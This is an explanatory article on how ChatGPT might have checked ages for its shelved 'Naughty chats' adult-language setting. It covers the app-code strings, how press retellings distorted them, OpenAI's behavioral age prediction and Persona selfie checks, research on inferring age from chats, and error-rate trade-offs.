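# Age verification for ChatGPT's planned "Naughty chats" setting

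## What the app code said about age checks

"Naughty chats" is an unreleased setting in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that would let it use adult-themed language with people aged 18 and over. On February 26, 2026, Android Authority's *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification* (2026) revealed the setting by reproducing a few lines of text from version 1.2026.055 of the ChatGPT Android app. OpenAI had been talking since October 2025 about allowing erotica for adults who had proved their age, a plan its executives and the press came to call "adult mode". The company shelved that plan a month after the article appeared.

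The app's code mentions an age check but doesn't describe it. Age assurance, the general term for methods of telling adults from minors, ranges from asking for a date of birth to scanning a passport. Reporters described the check based on what they knew of ChatGPT's existing ones, and much of what then circulated about selfies and ID documents relies on their descriptions.

### The wording

Android Authority printed strings (pieces of on-screen text) for the setting: the title "Naughty chats", a two-sentence description below it and a separate notice. The description begins, "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask."

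The word "setting" suggests an option in a menu, and Android Authority took it to be a toggle. The sentence doesn't specify whether it would be on or off by default. "When you ask" adds a second condition, since a user who had turned the setting on would still have to request the spicier language. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had similarly told a user on X in October 2025 that people "won't get it unless you ask for it", as PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reported.

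The strings refer to "language", which is narrower than coverage of adult mode might suggest. They do not mention images, audio, video or erotica, and "spicier" could describe anything from swearing to explicit sex scenes. Android Authority read the line as a loosening of both "language and behavioral guardrails", which goes a little beyond the text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* later supported the narrow reading, reporting that an OpenAI spokesperson described the planned release as capable of smut rather than pornography.

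The description ends with "Available to users 18+ only." This sets the minimum age at 18, with no exception for any country, but doesn't specify how the app would determine a user's age. Many websites with the same notice let in anyone who clicks a button.

Only the notice goes further: "To help keep ChatGPT appropriate for everyone, some settings require age verification." If "verification" is meant literally, the simple button would not be enough. The notice refers only to "some settings" and does not name Naughty chats. It probably applies to Naughty chats, because it appears beside that setting in the published list and the setting's description includes an age limit. But OpenAI could have written it as a general message for several restricted features.

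The term "age verification" does not specify a method, and in ChatGPT's own menus it covers more than document checks. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* directs users to a "Verify age" button, which opens a check by Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, another kind of proof, or both.

### What a teardown can show

Android apps come as package files called APKs. Anyone with the right software can unpack one and read much of its contents, which reporters call an APK teardown when they do it to find unannounced features. On-screen text is the easiest part to read because developers usually keep it in separate files for translators. Each line in Android Authority's list has a plus sign, which usually marks a line added in the new version of a file. The site had apparently compared two releases of the app, which would make the text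 new in February 2026.

Text in the app's code is good evidence of what OpenAI intended, but much weaker evidence of a working feature. Somebody wrote these sentences for ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI shipped them in its public app. However, software companies often ship a feature's text and screens before launch and keep the feature turned off from their own servers, so an app can contain text for a feature that doesn't work. The next release may reword or remove that text.

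The rule for deciding whether an account belongs to an adult would most naturally run on OpenAI's servers, where the account records are, and the app would only need to receive the result. A teardown of the app could therefore find the verification notice but miss the rule that triggers it. The strings don't name a verification method, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI hadn't chosen one by February.

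Android Authority warned that features predicted from work-in-progress code may never reach a public release, though in the same article it expected readers to learn more soon. On March 9 it reported that OpenAI had delayed adult mode to work on higher priorities, and on March 26 its article *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely.

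The March 9 article describes Naughty chats as a feature in development for adult mode. That connection isn't stated in the strings, so it is also an inference, though a strong one. Naughty chats and adult mode have the same age limit, both require the user to ask, and the strings appeared in the quarter when OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode.

### What OpenAI had announced

Altman made the promise publicly on October 14, 2025, writing on X that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" under a principle of treating adult users like adults. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) gave the expected date as around December. Altman presented the change as part of a general relaxation. He wrote that ChatGPT had been restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, and that the company now had the tools to relax the restrictions safely. He also tied the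 change to age checks, writing, in the wording PinkNews quoted, that erotica would come "as we roll out age-gating more fully". Neither his post nor the app four months later defined what verification meant.

Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, a report for Fortune, points out that OpenAI had already relaxed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in February 2025. The revised text permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, so the idea was less of a break than the headlines suggested. The October post added an age gate to keep minors from the looser treatment.

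Nolan also obtained the clearest account OpenAI gave that autumn of how the age check would work. The company said it was building a system to predict whether a user is over or under 18. If the system was not confident, ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version, and adults would have ways to prove their age and unlock adult capabilities. This is better evidence about the design than anything in the app, because it comes from the company and directly concerns adult content. But it predates the strings by four months and does not specify how adults would prove their age.

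On December 11, at a briefing on its new GPT-5.2 model, OpenAI moved the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, said it was still working to identify teens and not misidentify adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). That means avoiding both false acceptances, which let minors through as adults, and false rejections, which treat adults as minors. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so a company that wants both to be low has to predict age more accurately.

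Accounts differ on how firmly the launch depended on that improvement. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reports that OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction first. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's adult mode is coming* reports that there would be no rollout "unless and until" the age-prediction model proved effective. Both put the improvement before the launch, which the state of the technology explains. OpenAI was then testing the age-prediction model in a few countries, and the system card for GPT-5.2, the safety document published with that model, described the age-prediction rollout as in its "early stages". While age prediction was still being tested, one version of GPT-5.2 generally refused fewer requests for sexualized text, according to the same document.

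### Three kinds of check

ChatGPT already had a working system of age checks when the strings appeared. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) had covered its arrival on January 20, five weeks before the teardown. The system used three kinds of methods, which differ in what they require from the user.

OpenAI uses the term "age prediction" for software that estimates whether someone is likely to be under 18 from how they use their account and what they have stated. Users don't have to provide any new information.

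Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, and it can do so without identifying the person.

An ID check needs an official document, such as a passport or driver's license. The checker reads the date of birth from it and usually compares its photo with a new selfie to make sure the person presenting the document is its owner.

A selfie can serve two different purposes in an age check, and coverage of ChatGPT often confuses them. Facial age estimation uses the selfie itself as evidence of age, while an ID check uses it only to link a person to a document that gives their age. The Independent distinguished the two in January, reporting that an adult whom ChatGPT had wrongly labeled as under 18 could either upload a government ID or share a selfie with Persona, which would use AI to determine their age. IT Brief UK also described a choice between a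 live selfie and a photo of an ID, but then wrote that the process matches the user's face against the ID to confirm their date of birth, which can be true only for users who submit an ID.

Android Authority said there were "no direct clues" to how ChatGPT would check ages for Naughty chats, but thought there was "a good chance" that the toggle would rely on the new age prediction tool. If the tool could not determine an age, ChatGPT would treat the user as under 18, and a user who objected would send a selfie to Persona. The article's summary refers to a "selfie-based ID check", which could lead someone who read only the summary to expect to need a passport, but the body mentions no document.

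The guess was sensible. It fits the outline OpenAI had given Nolan in October and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, which lets users wrongly placed in the under-18 group verify their age with a selfie through Persona. OpenAI had little reason to build a second set of checks within weeks of launching the first. But sexual content might have called for a stricter test than the one that decides which safeguards apply to an ordinary account, and the strings don't rule that out.

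### How the guess became a requirement

Other outlets quickly picked up the story, including the technology sites TechBriefly and Dataconomy, where *ChatGPT's adult mode to be called "Naughty Chats"* (Çıtak, 2026) appeared a day after the find. The table compares the text in the app with these outlets' versions and with press descriptions of ChatGPT's existing checks.

| Point | Text in the app | Android Authority's reading | Other reports |
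|---|---|---|---|
| Need for an age check | "some settings require age verification" | Setting limited to adults; may use ChatGPT's existing checks | TechBriefly: the code "confirms" that a check is mandatory |
| Age prediction | No mention | "A good chance" | TechBriefly and Çıtak: presented as the first step |
| Selfie | No mention | For users who dispute being placed under 18 | TechBriefly and Çıtak: users not verified as adults must send one |
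| Outside company | No mention | Persona | TechBriefly and Çıtak: Persona |
| ID document | No mention | "ID check" in the summary only | The Independent and IT Brief UK: an option in ChatGPT's existing checks |

The account of the selfie changed most in the retelling. Android Authority describes it as a remedy for people whose age the software predicts wrongly, so an adult it classifies correctly might never see a camera prompt. Çıtak describes the prediction tool and the Persona selfie, then drops the hedge and says "this process is required" for the adult-themed features, which makes it unclear whether anyone could get in without a selfie. TechBriefly keeps closer to the original sequence but opens the passage with what the code "confirms", so a reader would naturally assume that the selfie and Persona details also came from the code.

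Çıtak writes that the setting is off by default, which is plausible but doesn't appear in the strings. The headline treats Naughty chats as the new name for all of adult mode. TechBriefly writes that "OpenAI stated" the mode would stay inactive until a user requests it. That claim is based on Altman's reply on X the previous October, which was about the planned erotica in general and came months before anyone outside the company had seen the setting's name.

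Both retellings also report that users cannot yet activate the feature. Çıtak attributes this to Android Authority, but its article doesn't say so. The two retellings may have shared another source. TechBriefly names the publisher Ziff Davis as the parent company of Android Authority and, a sentence later, of PCMag. Borrowing from a PCMag story and its disclosure notice would explain this confusion. Users may well be unable to activate the feature yet, but the published strings don't show this.

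In September 2025, before the strings appeared, OpenAI first announced age prediction and said it might ask for ID in some cases or countries. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quoted the company as calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" and a worthwhile one. The statement came a month before Altman mentioned erotica, but it covered ChatGPT as a whole, so an ID check for Naughty chats is a real possibility.

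The idea that Persona would check ages for the setting is also an extrapolation. In October 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) named a different company, Yoti, as the outside service that OpenAI used to check ages by photo or ID card. By January 2026, OpenAI was sending users to Persona. If the paper was right, OpenAI had changed services within about three months and could have changed again before a launch later in 2026.

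## How ChatGPT predicts age from account behavior

Age prediction comes before any selfie or ID check. OpenAI runs it in the background on ChatGPT's consumer plans and uses the result to help decide whether a person gets the adult version of ChatGPT or the restricted one for teenagers. Researchers call the method age inference. Biometric Update, in *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*, objected to OpenAI introducing another term while people in the field are still trying to agree on terminology.

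### What goes into a prediction

When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI named four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page still lists the first three but replaces stated age with "general topics you talk about". According to the page, OpenAI may put an account into the teen version even if its owner gave an adult's birth date at signup.

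IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测* (2026) reported on October 7 that OpenAI had updated the page that day, and Emarat Al Youm's *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026) stressed a day later that the prediction adds to the stated birth date and does not replace it. The system may have changed less than the page's wording, because OpenAI presents both lists as examples and could have been using topics from the start. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* had already mentioned occasional "language analysis" among the inputs in early 2026.

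Such signals might help because a student's use of ChatGPT probably follows the school day, and homework questions suggest that the user is in school. But teachers and parents also ask about homework, and many adults use ChatGPT at the same hours as teenagers. Even a long-standing account is weak evidence that the user is an adult. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so a person who signed up then at 13 could still be 17 four years later.

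OpenAI doesn't explain how much each signal counts or what it means by "general topics". It could be using coarse labels such as "school" or "tax", or having a model analyze the conversations themselves. Analyzing the conversations would reveal more about age but would be more intrusive.

### What comes out

ChatGPT predicts whether a user is under 18 or at least 18. Users can see this prediction in their account settings, but they can't edit their date of birth there.

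A model of this kind usually produces a probability that an account belongs to a minor, and the company chooses the cut-off for giving the account the teen version. If the probability is 30%, the owner keeps the adult version under a 50% cut-off but gets the teen version under a 20% cut-off. Lowering the cut-off correctly identifies more minors but also misclassifies more adults.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) introduced a default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT when a user's age is in doubt or the information is incomplete. The company repeated the rule in January. The rule favors wrongly restricting adults over wrongly giving teenagers the adult version. A practical argument for this is that an adult placed in the teen version has a reason to complain and a way to prove their age, while a teenager with the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. The current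 help page doesn't restate the rule, but the trigger it describes is a prediction that an account "may belong to someone under 18", which still sounds like a low bar.

Since August 18, 2026, the restricted version has been ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it covers users who give an age between 13 and 17 and users whom the system estimates to be under 18. The account stays active, but ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI shows no ads. A parent who has linked accounts can manage some settings but can't read the conversations. The roleplay restriction would matter most to an adult hoping to use something like Naughty chats.

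OpenAI warns that its age prediction for an account can change, moving the account into ChatGPT for Teens after its owner has been using the adult version. The owner then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. An adult moved this way can verify at any time.

For other users, the remedy is now less certain than it sounded in January, when OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. The help page now says that the availability of verification varies by account, and that a fault in the mobile apps shows the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it.

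Verifying age corrects a wrong prediction and stops future ones. OpenAI says people who don't want it to predict their age can verify with Persona instead, if their settings offer the option. But the settings don't show that option on accounts OpenAI already counts as adult, which makes it harder for those adults to opt out before a later prediction gets their age wrong. They can also object to age prediction by email.

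### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published the type of model it uses, the model's training data, the cut-off for classifying an account as a minor's, or the error rates.

The training data may matter most. To learn to tell minors from adults, a model needs examples of accounts whose owners' ages are known. Stated birth dates are plentiful, but they are wrong for the minors the system most needs to find, those who lied at signup. Results from Persona are more reliable, but many presumably come from adults contesting a wrong prediction, who are not typical of adults. OpenAI may have found ways around both problems, but nobody outside the company can check.

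To judge the system's errors, outsiders would need to know how often it classifies minors as adults (false acceptance) and adults as minors (false rejection). A single accuracy figure could mislead. If 5% of users were minors, a system that classified everyone as an adult would be 95% accurate but would identify no minors. Neither rate is public, apart from an error rate of about 12% that appeared in press reports.

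OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age". When it launched ChatGPT for Teens, it promised to publish more of what it was learning, and it has added under-18 evaluations to its system cards. But OpenAI describes those as tests of how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and sexual content for teenagers, not of whether the right people end up in the teen version. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists, among the open questions at the launch, how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. They wrote it for the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families.

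### Mistakes that users and testers have found

Adults began complaining while OpenAI was still testing the system. TechRadar reported that the system had put "more than a few" adult subscribers in the teen version. The reporter, apparently guessing, suggested that new accounts, late-night use or questions about teenage subjects might be the reason, even for longtime Pro subscribers.

TechRadar quotes two Reddit users who are angry about the selfie check for correcting wrong age predictions. One called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and the other threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for one. Neither quotation describes a wrong prediction.

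These complaints show that the system misclassifies some adults, which OpenAI never denied, but not how many. People whom the system classifies correctly don't post about it, and no one has compared the number of complaints with the number of adult accounts. Android Authority similarly wrote that YouTube's system had wrongly caught "countless" adults, which doesn't give an error rate either.

The opposite mistake, treating a minor as an adult, is harder to see from outside. Common Sense Media tested for it, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). Over a week, the nonprofit's testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user, including ones about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version.

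The testers then repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in at least one reply, writing that "at 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts were still classified as adult. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the formal assessment based on the same testing, reports the same result. Evidently the model that answers messages and the system that classifies accounts don't share all their information, or don't share it quickly.

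This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of OpenAI's default, because a week of chat about middle school from someone claiming to be 13 should leave the system less than confident that the user is an adult. The most likely explanation is that the system accepts an adult birth date as enough information at first and overrides it only after a good deal of contrary behavior. If so, the default protects fewer minors than its wording suggests, and a false birth date still gets a minor treated as an adult for at least a week.

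The test was limited because the users were testers playing teenagers, and their hours of use may have looked like an office worker's. Fowler doesn't give the number of accounts, and a system built on patterns over time may need more than seven days. Fowler reasonably replies that seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the nonprofit's findings and defended how it links accounts, but that defense concerns alerts to parents, not age prediction.

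### How much a conversation gives away

Two 2026 studies measured how well software can infer age from chatbot conversations. Neither tested OpenAI's system, but they give some idea of what is possible.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same dividing line that OpenAI uses, age 18. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese. About half were based on anonymized posts by people seeking psychological help, and the rest on topics from school textbooks and adult courses or exams. They made the adults hard to tell from teenagers by including many university students and people studying for a professional qualification. The final test used 1,665 dialogues, split evenly between minors and adults, in which nobody states an age or a school year.

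The researchers first asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge directly whether a speaker was a minor. They then gave the same model a framework of rules. It had to tie each clue to the person speaking, so that a parent asking about a child's homework would not count as a child, and support its verdict with words from the dialogue. It could also consult similar cases and details such as the timing of sessions. The table compares these methods with two smaller classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged speakers who were minors. The right-hand column is calculated from that figure and the make-up of the test set.

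| Method | Minors detected | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, a text classifier trained on the dialogues | 64% | about 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, a safety classifier retrained for the task | 53% | about 6% |
| Gemini, asked directly | 88% | about 18% |
| Gemini in the framework, without similar cases or timing | 92% | about 14% |
| Gemini in the full framework | 90% | about 6% |

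The last two rows show the trade-off OpenAI faces. Without the extra context, the system found slightly more minors but flagged more than twice as many adults. Even the best version missed about one minor in ten.

On a real service, where minors are unlikely to be half the users, adults would make up a larger share of the people the full framework flags. If one user in ten were a minor, it would flag about 90 minors and 56 adults in every thousand users, so more than a third of the people it sent to a teen version would be adults.

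People found the task hard too. Fifty adult readers without special training judged 40 dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 72.6% of the time. On the borderline cases they were right 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some conversations probably don't contain enough information for any reader to judge the user's age.

When a dialogue offered too little evidence, Zhang and colleagues' system classified the speaker as an adult, the opposite of OpenAI's approach. They note that this doesn't verify adulthood and that a deployed service could be more cautious. They also advise against using the output alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and they don't claim that their results on synthetic dialogues carry over to real platforms.

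In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories and gave their ages. The researchers removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to place each person in one of four age brackets: 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, or 45 and over.

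The large language model's weighted F1 score was 0.51, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms. That was better than always guessing the most common age bracket (0.23), but only slightly better than a conventional statistical model (0.48). The large language model correctly identified 69% of the 18- to 24-year-olds, its best result for any age group, but none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. The researchers read its explanations and found that it associated contemporary interests with youth, so it underestimated the age of an older user who discussed 3D modeling software.

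When the model settled on the right age bracket, it typically needed 70% of the person's history to do so, while gender and country usually needed only the first 5%. This fits the worry about new accounts. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's article had asked how many prompts a reliable conclusion would take, and for age it seems to take many.

Nobody in the study was under 18, so it didn't test the boundary that matters to OpenAI. Telling a 15-year-old from a 40-year-old may well be easier than sorting adults into ten-year brackets, and telling 17 from 18 is surely harder. OpenAI also has advantages that Zaman and Garimella gave up or never had. It can use what people say about themselves, it holds the account records, and it can train a model for this one purpose. Its system could be much better than either study's, but these results are no reason to assume it is close to error-free.

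### Hard to evade, and unpopular

In March 2026, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues published *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, which compares age inference with document checks, facial age estimation and parental controls. They found no clear data on how effective inference is. They rate its assurance level, meaning how far a service can rely on the result, as low in their analysis but "low-medium" in their summary table. They doubt that behavior can easily separate, for example, a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. They think inference may be more useful as a signal that a service should make a more precise check, which is roughly how OpenAI uses it for people who contest the result.

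They also see strengths in inference. It requires nothing from the user, and it is probably hard to evade because it draws on the whole history of an account. A teenager who can get an older sibling to take a selfie for an age check can't easily supply months of the sibling's conversations. Inference can also run continuously, and they think it is the only method they compare that might detect when an adult has set up an account and handed it to a child.

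OpenAI gives up that last advantage once a person verifies their age, because it then stops running predictions on the account. This is better for the adult's privacy, but if the adult passed the verified account on to a teenager, OpenAI would not run predictions on the teenager's use of it.

The method is weak on new accounts because it relies on account history. Lueks and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to open a series of short-lived accounts, dropping each one before the system has enough data to predict their age. Their larger objection is to the surveillance. A company that has to infer age has a reason to collect more data, keep it longer and push people to create accounts. Chatbot companies already hold much of the necessary data, which makes the method practical for ChatGPT but also sensitive, given what people tell a chatbot.

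The public seems to dislike having their age guessed from their online activity. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2024 Australian survey in which only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that does this, while about 38% were comfortable with giving a face scan or voice print. Adults and teenagers both rated activity tracking the least acceptable method, and people in focus groups called it inherently a breach of privacy.

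The survey asked about online activity in general, which sounds broader than a chatbot's own records, so ChatGPT users might object less. Lueks and colleagues also caution that survey answers may not match behavior, and they find the hostility somewhat remarkable because platforms already profile users for advertising. They report that some experts suggested inference might be more acceptable as a backup that runs in the background and prompts users to verify again when the signals don't match their verified age.

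## Whether a prediction would be enough to unlock the setting

The strings for Naughty chats don't show what an adult would have had to do to turn the setting on. OpenAI could have offered it immediately to every account that its software predicted belonged to an adult, and most people would never have seen a camera prompt. Or it could have required a selfie or an ID from everyone who wanted the setting, even if the software had predicted they were adults. The second design would have let in fewer minors, but far more adults would have had to send Persona a picture of themselves.

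### What the wording supports

The best evidence that every user would have had to prove their age is the notice in the app, "some settings require age verification". On its current help page, OpenAI uses "prediction" for what its own software does and "verify" for what people do with Persona. If "verification" has the same meaning in the notice, a prediction would not have been enough.

The help page also mentions a "separate required age-verification notice", which can have a deadline, so OpenAI can demand proof of age from particular accounts. The page doesn't explain who gets the notice or why, and it dates from months after OpenAI shelved adult mode, so a link between the notice and Naughty chats is only a possibility.

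Altman's phrase "erotica for verified adults" seems to support the same reading. Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* paraphrased it as mature content "for users who verify their age", which makes verification something each user does. Altman's full sentence, which Tom's Guide quotes, is less specific. It ties the erotica to "age-gating", and a verified adult could be any adult who had passed that age gate, by whatever means.

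A month earlier, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that an adult who asks for flirtatious talk "should get it", and that OpenAI would separate adults from minors by predicting their age, with an ID check only "in some cases or countries". OpenAI's companion post from the same day and its October answer to Nolan both mention proof of age only after describing what happens when the system is unsure, so under this plan proof is a fallback for doubtful cases.

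The reported reasons for the delays also support the reading that Persona's check was only a fallback. After Simo's December briefing, TechRadar reported that adult mode would use AI to infer users' ages before granting access. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, summarizing a Financial Times report, reported that the mode depended on working age verification, which OpenAI did not yet have. Yet OpenAI had been sending users to Persona since January. If everyone who wanted erotica had to pass Persona's check, errors in the age prediction would have mattered much less, and OpenAI would have had less reason to wait for a better model. It might still have wanted a better model for the ordinary teen protections, or as a first filter before the selfie.

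OpenAI's menus now offer age verification only as a fallback, hiding the "Verify age" option from accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. Those users would need the option if everyone had to prove their age to use Naughty chats. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, an account that the company identifies as an adult's also automatically gains the "features and settings available to adults". If Naughty chats had counted as one of those settings, a prediction would have unlocked it. The current menu design is weaker evidence about early 2026, when IT Brief UK reported that users could verify in advance, and OpenAI could have put a separate verification button beside the new setting.

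Nearly all of this would fit a design in which the notice appears only when someone ChatGPT treats as a minor tries to turn the setting on. That person would have to verify their age, while an adult with a long-standing account would never see the notice. Android Authority's guess that age prediction would be enough would then be compatible with the text it found. This is the most likely design, at least in countries that don't require stricter checks, though the plain wording of the notice is the main reason to doubt it.

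### The 12% figure

If a prediction could unlock the setting, the number of minors who got in would depend heavily on how often the software mistook minors for adults. The only public figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

Other outlets disagree about when the figure applied. Engadget says it was at "one point", while The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says "at times". Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, gives no time limit. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, attributes the figure to inside sources and treats the problem as continuing. If the rate came from one point in testing, it might not describe the version OpenAI would have launched.

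At the end of March, Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put the error rate above 10%. It didn't specify the kind of error, so this could be a rounded version of the same figure, a later measurement, or a rate that also counts misclassified adults.

OpenAI did not dispute the 12% figure in the reply Engadget reports. It said that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. The figure is not surprising for this kind of software, since the best system in Zhang and colleagues' test on synthetic dialogues missed about one minor in ten.

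The Journal also reported that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. At a 12 percent error rate, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million of them as adults. Those minors could have reached the setting, but they would still have had to turn it on and then ask for the spicier language. Engadget wrote that the error rate would have meant millions of minors "accessing erotic chats", while The Decoder wrote, more carefully, that it "could give" millions of teenagers access. Nobody has published an estimate of how many would have taken both steps. If one in four did, 3 million minors would have seen the spicier language, and if one in a hundred did, 120,000 would have.

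The estimate of 12 million could be too high or too low. OpenAI explained in January that ChatGPT automatically restricts teenagers who give their real age at signup. If the 12% describes only minors who had not done so, it applies to fewer than 100 million people. But predictions change over time, so more than 12% of minors might spend part of a year in the adult version. Teenagers who wanted Naughty chats would also have a reason to give a false birth date and avoid mentioning school, which could make the error rate higher among those who tried than among minors in general.

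An average also doesn't show differences by age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), which studies software that checks ID applicants' declared ages against their photos, notes that error rates would be higher for people close to an age limit than the rates it reports for the whole population. ChatGPT's system uses different evidence but probably has the same weakness, so many of the minors it mistakes for adults may be 16 or 17.

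### What a stricter cut-off costs

The 12% false acceptance rate is the share of minors treated as adults, not a share of all users. No reporter has obtained the false rejection rate, the share of adults treated as minors, so the example below assumes 5%.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 users that includes 100 minors would be close to ChatGPT's own mix in early 2026. Republic World reported 800 million weekly users in January, and 100 million minors would be one in eight of them.

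The software flags 88 of the 100 minors and passes the other 12. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 adults and passes the other 855. About a third of the 133 flagged accounts therefore belong to adults.

Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, only 12 of the 867 accounts that pass belong to minors. OpenAI could truthfully report that nearly 99% of the accounts with access to the setting belonged to adults, even though the system had missed about one minor in eight.

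To let fewer minors through, OpenAI could demand more certainty before it treats someone as an adult. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) sets out the calculation for software that estimates age from a photo of the back of a hand. The model produces a best guess of the person's age, μ, and a measure of its own uncertainty, σ. The probability that the person is an adult is then

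p(adult) = 1 − Φ((18 − μ) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a particular value. The system admits anyone whose probability reaches a chosen threshold and sends everyone else to age verification. That is the fallback design again, with a hand photo in place of account behavior.

Suppose the uncertainty is six years, roughly the average error of the best model in that study. With a threshold of 50%, a user with a predicted age of 18 could unlock the setting. A threshold of 80% would raise the required prediction to about 23, and 95% would raise it to about 28. Stricter thresholds stop more minors who seem older than they are, but also require many people in their twenties to prove their age.

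The next table applies the idea to the 1,000 users. It assumes that the software's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for minors and one for adults, spaced so that a single cut-off produces the 12% and 5% above. Real scores would be less regular, so only the general pattern matters.

| Cut-off | Minors passed, of 100 | Adults flagged, of 900 | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
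| Looser | 20 | 22 | 22% |
| As in the example | 12 | 45 | 34% |
| Stricter | 5 | 108 | 53% |
| Very strict | 1 | 280 | 74% |

Reducing the number of minors who pass from 12 to 5 more than doubles the number of adults flagged. Reducing it to one requires flagging nearly a third of all adults.

Where to set the cut-off depends on which mistake does more harm, and to whom. In one of its two approaches, *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* chooses the smallest safety margin around the age limit that keeps false acceptance at 1% or less. The researchers note that they read this margin off their test data, so they have not validated it independently. When an estimate conflicts with an applicant's declared age by more than the margin, an official reviews the case, which takes the ID office staff time. At ChatGPT the burden would fall on a large number of adults,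 since 5% of 700 million adult users is 35 million people.

### Three possible gates

How the age prediction is combined with the selfie or ID check affects the result as much as the accuracy of either one. Let a be the share of minors who would pass the prediction, and p the share who would pass the selfie or ID check.

If either check is enough, a is the share of minors who get in through a wrong prediction. The remaining 1 − a can still try the selfie or ID check, and p of them succeed, so the total share of minors who get in is a + (1 − a)p. If everyone must prove their age, the prediction has no effect and the total is p. If a user must pass both checks, the total is a × p, provided that errors in the two checks are independent.

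The table uses the reported 12% for a. The 5% for p is an assumption, not a measurement of Persona's accuracy. The last column assumes that all 900 adults in the example want the setting.

| Gate | Minors who get in | Adults who must send a selfie or ID, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Either check is enough | 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 16.4% | 45 |
| Proof from everyone | 5% | 900 |
| Both checks required | 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.6% | 855 (the other 45 are refused) |

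The fallback design, where either check is enough, lets in more minors than either check would alone because it gives each minor two chances to pass. OpenAI offers the selfie check to adults misclassified as minors, but minors whom the software classified correctly can try it too. A better selfie check would help only a little, because 12% of minors would still get in through the prediction even if Persona never made a mistake.

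These percentages assume that every minor tries to get in, so they are better read as shares of the minors who want the setting. They also assume that each minor tries only once. If a minor could take the selfie check three times, with an independent 5% chance of passing each time, the chance of passing at least once would be about 14%.

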